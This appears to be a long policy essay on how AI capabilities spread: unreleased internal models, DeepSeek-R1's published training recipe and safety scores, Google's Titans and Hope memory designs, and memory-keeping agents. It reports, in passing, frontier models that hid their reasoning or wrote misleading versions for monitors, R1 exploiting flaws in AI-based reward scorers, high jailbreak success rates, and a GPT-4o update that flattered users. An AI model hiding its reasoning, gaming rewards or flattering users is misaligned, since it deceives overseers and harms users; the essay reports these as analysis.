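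Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

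OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources are anonymous and Axios did not publish the tests, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were. Outsiders can now confirm, however, that the companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. An internal model from August already had almost the same pre-training loss as Fable 5.2, but the public didn't learn of its results until December.

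Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it or training their own models on its outputs. But it also prevents independent researchers from finding the model's flaws, and the developer can still use the model for AI research. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models.

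Secrecy about techniques can conceal safety evidence even when a company invites outsiders in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other AI developers. That is a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, and withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

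Secrecy also makes AI harder to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for regulating the most advanced models, but several of the most capable Claude models fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. If the techniques that make models efficient stay secret, regulators will not know how far to lower the threshold, and laws based on computation will continue to exclude capable models.

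Companies could publish measurements without publishing methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks them to release data on their algorithmic progress so that outsiders can assess whether AI systems that improve AI could cause progress to accelerate rapidly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check claims that the public has to take on trust, but METR's experience suggests that they will also need a firm right to publish what they find.

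## DeepSeek-R1: a published recipe for training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how to train such a model.

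Outsiders could now run R1, train smaller models on its answers, or apply the method to their own models. Because DeepSeek released the model and the method together, it is hard to tell how much the method mattered compared with the model. DeepSeek ran one experiment that helps separate the two, in which it trained the same small model to reason once with the method alone and once on R1's answers.

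### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models trained from V3-Base, an open DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to continue text. R1-Zero learned to reason purely by trial and error, and R1 had further training to make its output readable and useful.

Developers usually begin by training such a model on solutions that people have written. DeepSeek skipped this for R1-Zero. Written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to the answer, and a model that imitates people may never find a better method. R1-Zero practised instead on questions with answers that a program could check. Each training step went like this:

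1. The program picked 32 questions.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each one, giving its reasoning before the result.
3. A fixed rule scored every answer. A mathematical result earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it did not, while computer code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and its result in the right places.
4. The program compared each score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
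5. It adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The rule did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the model could reason in any way that led to correct results. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, this kind of training suits mathematics and code because their answers can be checked, whereas people's preferences about text are subjective.

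The comparison in step 4 gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If *r* is an answer's score, its advantage *A* is:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training reinforces the two correct answers as strongly as it discourages the two wrong ones.

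If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question affects training more than a success on an easy one. If all four answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from their correctness. The model therefore has to solve hard questions occasionally before training can make it solve them often, which helps explain why the method needs a strong starting model.

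The formula keeps the model from changing too abruptly in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain by making an answer more or less likely, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well a half-finished answer will score. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult because the model may later revise its reasoning. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with the usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore that it needed less memory and less tuning.

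DeepSeek researchers had already published GRPO in 2024. The R1 paper's larger contribution was to show that GRPO, simple scoring rules and a strong base model were enough to get close to o1's performance. Other developers learned that they could leave out more complicated methods.

### What R1-Zero and R1 achieved

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question.

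The model's answers also became longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" went from almost absent to common after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to reflect on its work. However, they doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy at that point to the change.

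R1-Zero was poor at general writing, and its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the trial-and-error training with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and combined them with 200,000 examples of other tasks for another round of training. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

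Those scores came from other AI models, since no simple rule can measure helpfulness. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one run, its helpfulness score kept rising while it got worse at programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could add such scores only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

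| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | Not reported | 75% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces, share of human contestants beaten | 80.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

R1 performed roughly as well as a version of o1 released about a month earlier. For most of these tests, DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China. R1 scored slightly below o1 on the 2025 AIME, which is the fairest mathematics test because its questions came out after R1's training.

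Guo and colleagues also describe what failed. They tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but could not define a step clearly or judge it reliably. They tried a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Their first attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Like the speedrun's logs, this record can save other laboratories from repeating the same failures.

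### Peer review, cost and safety tests

A revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to referees' comments, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added details about its training data and safety.

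The new version put the cost of training at $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1. These figures are based on renting each chip for $2 an hour. They leave out salaries, preliminary experiments on smaller models, and the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model.

The figure is therefore far below the cost of developing R1, but it is a useful guide to what another group would pay to repeat the reasoning training. DeepSeek had already released the base model's weights, so that group would not have to spend the $6 million again, which made the technique about 20 times cheaper to use.

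For the safety tests, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects including discrimination, crime and self-harm. It then combined the questions with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| System | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filters | 8.5% | 4.3% |
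| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Guo and colleagues call R1's built-in safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for direct questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison favours the closed models, since their results include whatever filters their developers run. But people who download R1 run it without filters unless they add their own, so 85.9% is the relevant figure for them.

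R1 also did much worse than V3, which shares its base model. Training R1 to reason may have weakened its refusals, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. An answer labeled "unsafe" is not always dangerous, either. On HarmBench, a separate public test, R1 scored 35% for safety without its filters, and DeepSeek attributes its poor result there to intellectual property questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

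OpenAI spent nine months studying GPT-2 before releasing the largest version. DeepSeek gathered some of its rivals' safety scores in April 2025, three months after releasing R1's weights. By the time *Nature* published the paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, and DeepSeek could not have withdrawn it regardless of the test results.

### Replications and copied answers

Other laboratories soon tried to reproduce the results. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that their attempts suggested the recipe worked well without copying another company's model. Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought R1 might have inspired, in one way or another, almost all reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025. Sun was giving an impression rather than a count, and some of those researchers would have tried to copy o1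 even without R1.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that it made by distillation. It trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The smallest model solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on advanced science.

Training the 32-billion-weight model this way would cost only about $3,000, by a rough calculation that uses DeepSeek's assumed rental price for chips. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. The calculation assumes six operations per weight for each token and chips running at 40% of their top speed.

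DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, as it had trained R1-Zero, to compare this method with copying R1's answers. Training ran for over 10,000 steps, and the model generated more than five million answers. It solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the version trained only to copy R1's answers solved 72.6%. The copying version also scored higher in science (62.1% to 55.0%) and programming (57.2% to 40.2%).

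Alibaba's earlier reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, had already scored 50.0% on the AIME problems. Using the published technique on a model of this size therefore gave no improvement over one people could already download, whereas training on R1's answers gave a score more than 20 points higher. This is one experiment on one base model, and better settings might have helped the trial-and-error version, but the gap is large and the second method took much less computation.

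DeepSeek could generate the copied answers only because it had first used the technique on a much larger model. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the paper was most useful to developers who had large models. Groups with smaller budgets gained more from the weights and the answers, and could benefit without understanding the method.

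### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this, R1 would be weaker evidence that the published technique works, since some of its ability would have come from o1.

DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included web pages containing many answers from those models, but said it had not collected these answers on purpose. Tunstall could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was right, and the company did not publish its training data with the paper.

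An experiment with an older model gives some independent support. DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own version trained to follow instructions. Alibaba could not have trained the older model on o1's answers, so the technique can improve reasoning without them. This does not rule out that R1 copied o1, but copying is not needed to explain R1's results.

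In any case, OpenAI's secrecy held for only a few months. QwQ-32B-Preview appeared in 2024, before DeepSeek's paper, so at least two Chinese companies were already building reasoning models without a published recipe from OpenAI. Other well-funded developers would probably have worked out a similar method soon afterwards. The paper saved them some months of experiments, and probably saved universities and smaller companies much more time.

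### How far open models trail closed ones

One measure of capability diffusion is how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to match today's best closed model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this takes 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and report that DeepSeek then narrowed the gap. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the lag at 6 to 12 months, based on studies from 2024 and 2025.

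Two estimates from 2026 are at the lower end. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber abilities. The estimates cover different abilities, so they don't show exactly how fast the gap is closing. Comparing only released models also understates the closed companies' lead, because they have stronger models they haven't released.

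The lag gives defenders time to prepare. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two closed OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027.

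The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, to install security fixes within hours. Many organisations take far longer, so a few months may not be enough for them.

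### Attackers using cheap open models

Attackers are already using weaker models than these. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). They used software that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and try to exploit them one after another. Security professionals originally designed such software to test their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to other companies' models bought from illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers broke into the systems of others.

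Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described a case from Argentina. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation and asked a model to find a way in, without suggesting where to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw. Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left such decisions to AI agents, and that suitable software could turn even older open models such as DeepSeek's into powerful attack tools.

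This is stronger evidence of misuse than anyone found for GPT-2, but to judge the marginal risk we need to know what the attackers would have done without open models. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". Attackers had gained speed and persistence at low cost. Some used resold access to hosted models, so they would have had AI even if nobody had released any weights. Neither news report gives the share of attacks that relied on open models.

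Lower costs can matter a great deal even without new capabilities. An attacker who once had to pick a few promising targets can now try thousands, including small organisations that were not worth the effort before. In an earlier assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC predicted that most groups would adapt commercial and open models, and judged that releasing capable open models probably made it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence.

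The attacks are much harder to connect to the technique in DeepSeek's paper. Reasoning training probably helps an agent work on its own for 90 minutes, but Loui did not single out R1, and nobody has compared attacks with and without reasoning models. These attackers needed a working model and software to direct it, and they would have had the same model if DeepSeek had released R1 without the paper. With only the paper, they would have had to wait for someone else to train and release a model.

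Other misuse depends directly on access to model weights. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that researchers have found open text models adapted specifically for malicious tasks.

### Safety research and removable safeguards

R1 also let safety researchers outside the large companies examine the internals of a model close to the best available. Casper and colleagues cite it as an example of how open weights enable independent safety research. Researchers can also read all of R1's reasoning, though they disagree about how much they can learn from it.

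*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists further benefits. Security testers can practise with the same models and tools that attackers use. Defenders can look for flaws in their systems by running a model on their own computers, without sending details to an AI company.

The main objection to open models is that users can remove their safeguards, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this is true of R1. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open text models to remove safeguards, and developers can at best make doing so expensive. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on ordinary data for a harmless purpose.

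Closed models have safety failures too, but their developers can correct them. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released later that year, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the most advanced open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes expensive chips and skilled staff. DeepSeek's instructions for running the full R1 model, which call for 16 data-centre chips, partly support this. But the protection is temporary, because DeepSeek also released versions small enough for an ordinary laptop along with R1, and attackers can rent computing power. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has an interest in how people judge open models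 because it develops them, including the one that Anthropic described as a major cyber risk.

The framework nevertheless recommends stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. A company that runs its own model as a service can accept a more dangerous ability if it can monitor users and step in later. The developer of an open model has to decide what to accept before release, and should base that decision on how the model behaves without filters and after someone has tampered with it.

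## Titans and Nested Learning: memory methods published without official code

DeepSeek released a method and a finished model together. Google published detailed papers on Titans and Hope, two designs for models that learn while people use them, but has not released official code or trained models for either. Titans and Hope are therefore a rough test of how much other people can do with a paper alone.

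### Why a language model forgets a conversation

A language model holds information in its weights and its context. The weights contain what it learned in training, and developers normally leave them unchanged after release. The context is the text it is working on, such as the user's messages, its own replies and any attached documents. During a conversation, a transformer keeps the key and value of every token in the context, but the program discards them when the conversation ends. Since the weights haven't changed either, nothing carries over to the next conversation. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but loses this knowledge before the next conversation.

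Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Products that seem to remember their users usually save written notes and add them to later prompts, without changing the model's weights.

Continuing to train the weights on new text can add knowledge, but it can also destroy skills the same weights already hold, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining the whole model on old and new text together costs too much to do often. Keeping everything in the context soon takes a lot of computation, because attention has to make so many comparisons.

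### How the Titans memory works

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) puts a small neural network inside a larger model and updates the small network's weights as the model processes text. Attention covers only the nearby text, while the small network stores useful information from further back. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

For each token, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v*, much as a transformer does. The memory *M* should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is the squared distance between its answer and the right one:

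ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The program then updates the memory:

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

- *x*ₜ is token number *t*, written as a list of numbers.
- *M*ₜ₋₁ and *M*ₜ are the memory's weights before and after that token.
- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to those weights. It is large when the memory's answer was far off, so the paper uses it as a measure of surprise.
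- *θ*ₜ is the step size, which sets how strongly the memory reacts to a surprise.
- *S*ₜ is the resulting change, and *S*ₜ₋₁ is the change made for the previous token.
- *η*ₜ is the share of the previous change that carries over.
- *α*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory to erase.

The model sets *α*, *η* and *θ* afresh for every token, using rules it learned in ordinary training.

Suppose the memory is a single number, so the error is (*Mk* − *v*)² and the gradient is 2*k*(*Mk* − *v*). Let *M* start at 0, with *k* = 1, *v* = 1, *θ* = 0.25 and both *η* and *α* at 0. The gradient is −2, so the memory rises by 0.25 × 2, to 0.5. If the same token appears again, the gradient is −1 and the memory rises by 0.25, to 0.75. The second step is half as large because the memory was already halfway to the right answer.

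A more surprising token moves the memory further. If the first value had been 3 instead of 1, the gradient would have been −6 and the memory would have moved to 1.5, three times as far.

With *η* at 0.5, half of the first change carries over into the second, and the memory reaches 1 instead of 0.75. This helps the model store the text that follows a surprise, which may be important even if it isn't surprising. With *α* at 0.1 in the second step (and *η* back at 0), the memory first loses a tenth of its 0.5 and ends at 0.7. Some forgetting is necessary because a small network would otherwise fill up during a long text.

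To look something up, the model passes a query through the memory, which leaves the memory unchanged. When *M* is 0.75, a query of 1 returns 0.75 instead of the correct value, 1. The memory is therefore approximate, whereas attention keeps an exact record of every token it covers.

Titans compares several ways of connecting the memory to attention. The design that works best on long texts splits them into segments. Before processing each segment, the model retrieves related material from the memory and places it in front of the segment. Attention then determines how much of that material to use.

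The largest model in the Titans paper, with 760 million weights, averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. When the task was to find one word hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three rival designs that also compress their input failed every time.

Titans also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through very long documents. In the main comparison, however, only Titans had extra training for the test. The *Nested Learning* paper later acknowledged that small models of this kind can do much worse without such training.

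Titans lets a model handle much longer conversations, but it doesn't give the model lasting memory either. Behrouz and colleagues point out that whatever this kind of memory learns is lost once the context is removed.

### Hope: parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* treats a model as a set of learning processes, each updating on its own schedule. In a transformer, attention responds to every token, while the rest of the network never changes after training. The paper's new design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at different intervals between these extremes.

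Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, respectively. Each adds up its gradients over its interval and then changes its weights in one step. The fastest block makes ten updates for every one by the slowest, so it adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The slowest block keeps knowledge longer. If one block loses a fact, another may still hold it, and the links between the blocks can help restore it.

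Hope also changes how it learns as it reads. It updates the parts of the network that compute keys and values, which stay fixed after training in Titans, along with the parts that set the step size and the rate of forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Hope as a variant of Titans and a proof of concept.

The table gives average scores on tests of language and common sense from the *Nested Learning* paper.

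| Model size and training text | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million weights, 30 billion tokens | 50.1% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

Hope, which replaces attention with a self-modifying memory, was far worse than a transformer at retrieving exact details. When a text of 16,000 tokens contained several hidden items and the model had to find the right one, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. Another version of Hope, which keeps ordinary attention and adds only the multi-speed blocks, scored 60.8%.

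Behrouz and colleagues also converted existing Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights by putting the models' own blocks on different update schedules and training the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. Ordinary Llama lost most of what it had gained, but Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what ordinary Llama could do when it learned each language separately.

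The conversion matters for the spread of capabilities because anyone can download Llama. The extra training for the 8-billion-weight model would cost roughly $1,000, on the same assumptions as the estimate for copying R1's answers. Hope's additional updates would raise the cost, but a university could still afford it, so the main obstacle is knowing how to do the conversion.

Google's Nested Learning paper also drew on open work. Its M3 method builds on Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, by adding a second, slower memory of past gradients. M3 reached a lower error than Muon on a large image collection but ran more slowly.

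### Sleep and dreaming

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) try to help a language model retain new knowledge. Their model alternates between wake time, when it takes in new text, and sleep, when it processes what it has already learned without taking in more.

The first stage of sleep, called consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one before the fast block overwrites it:

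1. The program calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the update responds as the model without it did.
4. It applies the update and clears any temporary weights that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.

The slower block's old weights stay frozen in step 3. This protects what they already store, but it also means the model needs more weights as it learns. In practice, developers can include spare weights from the start and switch them on as needed.

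In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts based on what it has read. The program picks the promising ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that made a copy better at the task. This stage builds on SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model also writes its own training material.

In one experiment, models were trained on 200 passages and then answered questions without access to the passages. They answered 32.0% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.2% with SEAL and 46.2% with the full sleep method. Without the practice texts produced by dreaming, the sleep method scored only 36.2%, so most of the benefit came from those texts, an idea that MIT had already published.

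The method also scored 80% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so the difference is three more successes out of 40.

Each training step of the sleep method took about four times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. In mathematics, however, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as the sleep method to reach the same scores.

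### What Google released, and when

The Titans paper came out around the start of 2025. Behrouz and colleagues wrote that they intended to release their code "soon" and would report results for larger models in the next version. On 17 January, The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* also said the code was expected soon. The same article, updated about a year after the paper, reports that Google had by then explained the design on its research blog. *Titans* was a poster at NeurIPS 2025.

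Google does not seem to have released the Titans code since. Researchers in Rome were still working without it in October 2025, and Feedbagel's *Google's Titans Architecture*, a summary on a news aggregator, also reports that no official code exists. In *HOPE*, smallhours19, who developed an unofficial version of Hope, states that Google has released neither code nor weights for that model.

The sleep method was introduced more slowly. A version of the paper became public in September 2025, and the current version followed in June 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

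Google had promised to publish the Titans code, so it does not appear to have held the code back for safety reasons. The delay could be due to commercial caution or to the work of preparing internal software for outsiders. Either way, only the code was delayed, whereas the embargo reported at Google DeepMind delays the papers themselves.

### What outsiders rebuilt

Other people soon wrote their own code. Ecosyste.ms (2025), a directory of open-source software, lists an unofficial version of Titans from 25 February 2025, about eight weeks after the paper. PyPI's *Titans* is another, available as an installable package for use with PyTorch. Showing that such a program does the same thing as Google's is much harder than writing one.

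*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) describes the difficulties of reimplementing Titans without official code. The three researchers, at Sapienza University of Rome, could not tell from the original paper whether the model should make its predictions from the last segment of a text or from all the segments. The paper also left unclear how to shorten the output after adding retrieved material to the input, and whether developers should stack several copies of the design or use just one. It omitted the number of attention heads and layers. The researchers had to try several plausible answers to such questions.

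Their results support part of the original claim. In a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, adding the memory raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, still slightly below an established model's 0.45. They also tested the models on filling in missing words in news articles, but every version got only about 5% of the words right, so the small differences between them mean little.

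The clearest mismatch was in forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers. The memory's error was 0.487 in the Rome study, compared with 0.420 in Google's paper. But iTransformer's error was also higher in the Rome study, at 0.493 compared with 0.454, so differences in the set-up probably explain part of the gap. The memory beat iTransformer in both studies, by 0.034 in Google's but only 0.005 in the Rome study.

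Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of a trained model and updated only the memory on new text. Accuracy hardly changed over 50 passes through the data and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts may have produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The result suggests that updating the memory alone may not add lasting knowledge. It does not refute Google's main result, because their longest texts had 512 tokens, while Google reported success with texts of more than two million.

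The unofficial version of Hope is smaller still. It has 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth as many as Google's largest Hope model, and trains in seven hours on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. smallhours19 had to make choices that the paper leaves open and keep training stable with measures that the paper does not mention. The developer published a list of both, along with the training log. In a test with 40 examples, the model recalled hidden details better than a control. But it reads individual bytes rather than tokens, so its scores are weak evidence of whether Google's figures are right.

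Readers can check some results without code. Both *Titans* and *Nested Learning* report an average of 47.3% for a rival design called TTT at 760 million weights, but the eight scores listed beside it average 49.4%. The error does not affect Google's lead. Readers could find it because the table includes the individual scores, but they cannot check unreleased code for similar mistakes.

### How much the missing code slowed people

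Keller Jordan announced Muon about two months before the Titans paper, and anyone could run the speedrun code that contained it. Nine months after Muon's announcement, two Chinese companies had trained large models with it, but nine months after the Titans paper, researchers were still trying to work out how its parts fitted together. Code is not the only difference between the two methods, because a developer can switch to Muon by replacing one part of a training program, while Titans requires a new network design and new ways of running it efficiently.

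The missing code probably hindered large developers the least, since they would need to rewrite research code for their own chips anyway. A university group may spend months guessing at details, as Connor Leahy had to with GPT-2, and still not know whether a poor result comes from the method or from its own mistakes. Safety researchers who want to study how such a memory behaves face the same problem.

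Without Google's code, other researchers still pursued the broader goal of building models that keep learning. On 25 May 2026, a week before the current version of Google's sleep paper, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland published *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep*. Behrouz and colleagues list more than a dozen related methods from 2026. One of them, Online Experiential Learning, collects lessons from a model's work after release, trains them into the model's weights and repeats the process.

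By their account, these methods train models of a fixed size and do not use a chain of blocks with different speeds. So other groups have taken up the goal faster than Google's particular design. The missing code may be one reason, but they may have found simpler methods that worked well enough. In either case, withholding the code did little to keep others from gaining the general ability.

### What remains untested

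The largest model trained from scratch with these designs in Google's papers has 1.3 billion weights, and the largest existing model converted to use them has about 8 billion. Kimi K2, by comparison, has a trillion. A technique's value can change with model size, so these results are weak evidence of how well the designs would work in the best current models.

Cost is another open question. A company can now serve millions of people with one set of weights. If the weights change with each person's conversations, the company has to store and load a separate set of changes for each person, or combine what the model learns from different people.

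It is also unclear how long the learning can continue. Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope has not "solved" catastrophic forgetting, because a network with limited capacity must lose something to make room. The sleep method adds capacity, but its test of learning new facts covered 200 passages, far less than an assistant might read in a year of work. The sleep paper also cites a study in which a related kind of self-training cut performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%.

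This work hardly addresses safety. The Titans paper briefly mentions privacy as a problem with networks that memorise their training data. The conclusions of all three papers discuss performance and forgetting, but not misuse or the effect of continued learning on a model's safeguards. The sleep paper's survey of related research includes a method for transferring safe behaviour from widely spoken languages to less common ones, which suggests that similar training could help preserve refusals. Google's experiments measured whether models kept their skills as they learned, but not whether they kept refusing harmful requests.

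## Open-source agents with lasting memory

Google's memory methods are still prototypes, but many people already use AI agents that remember things by saving notes in files. OpenClaw was the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). It is free, open-source scaffolding with no AI model of its own. It connects a model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to the user's files, messages and online accounts.

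Developers test a model before release, when the notes an agent will later write do not yet exist. Experiments since 2025 suggest that these notes can undo part of a model's safety training, even when nobody is trying to cause harm.

### How OpenClaw spread

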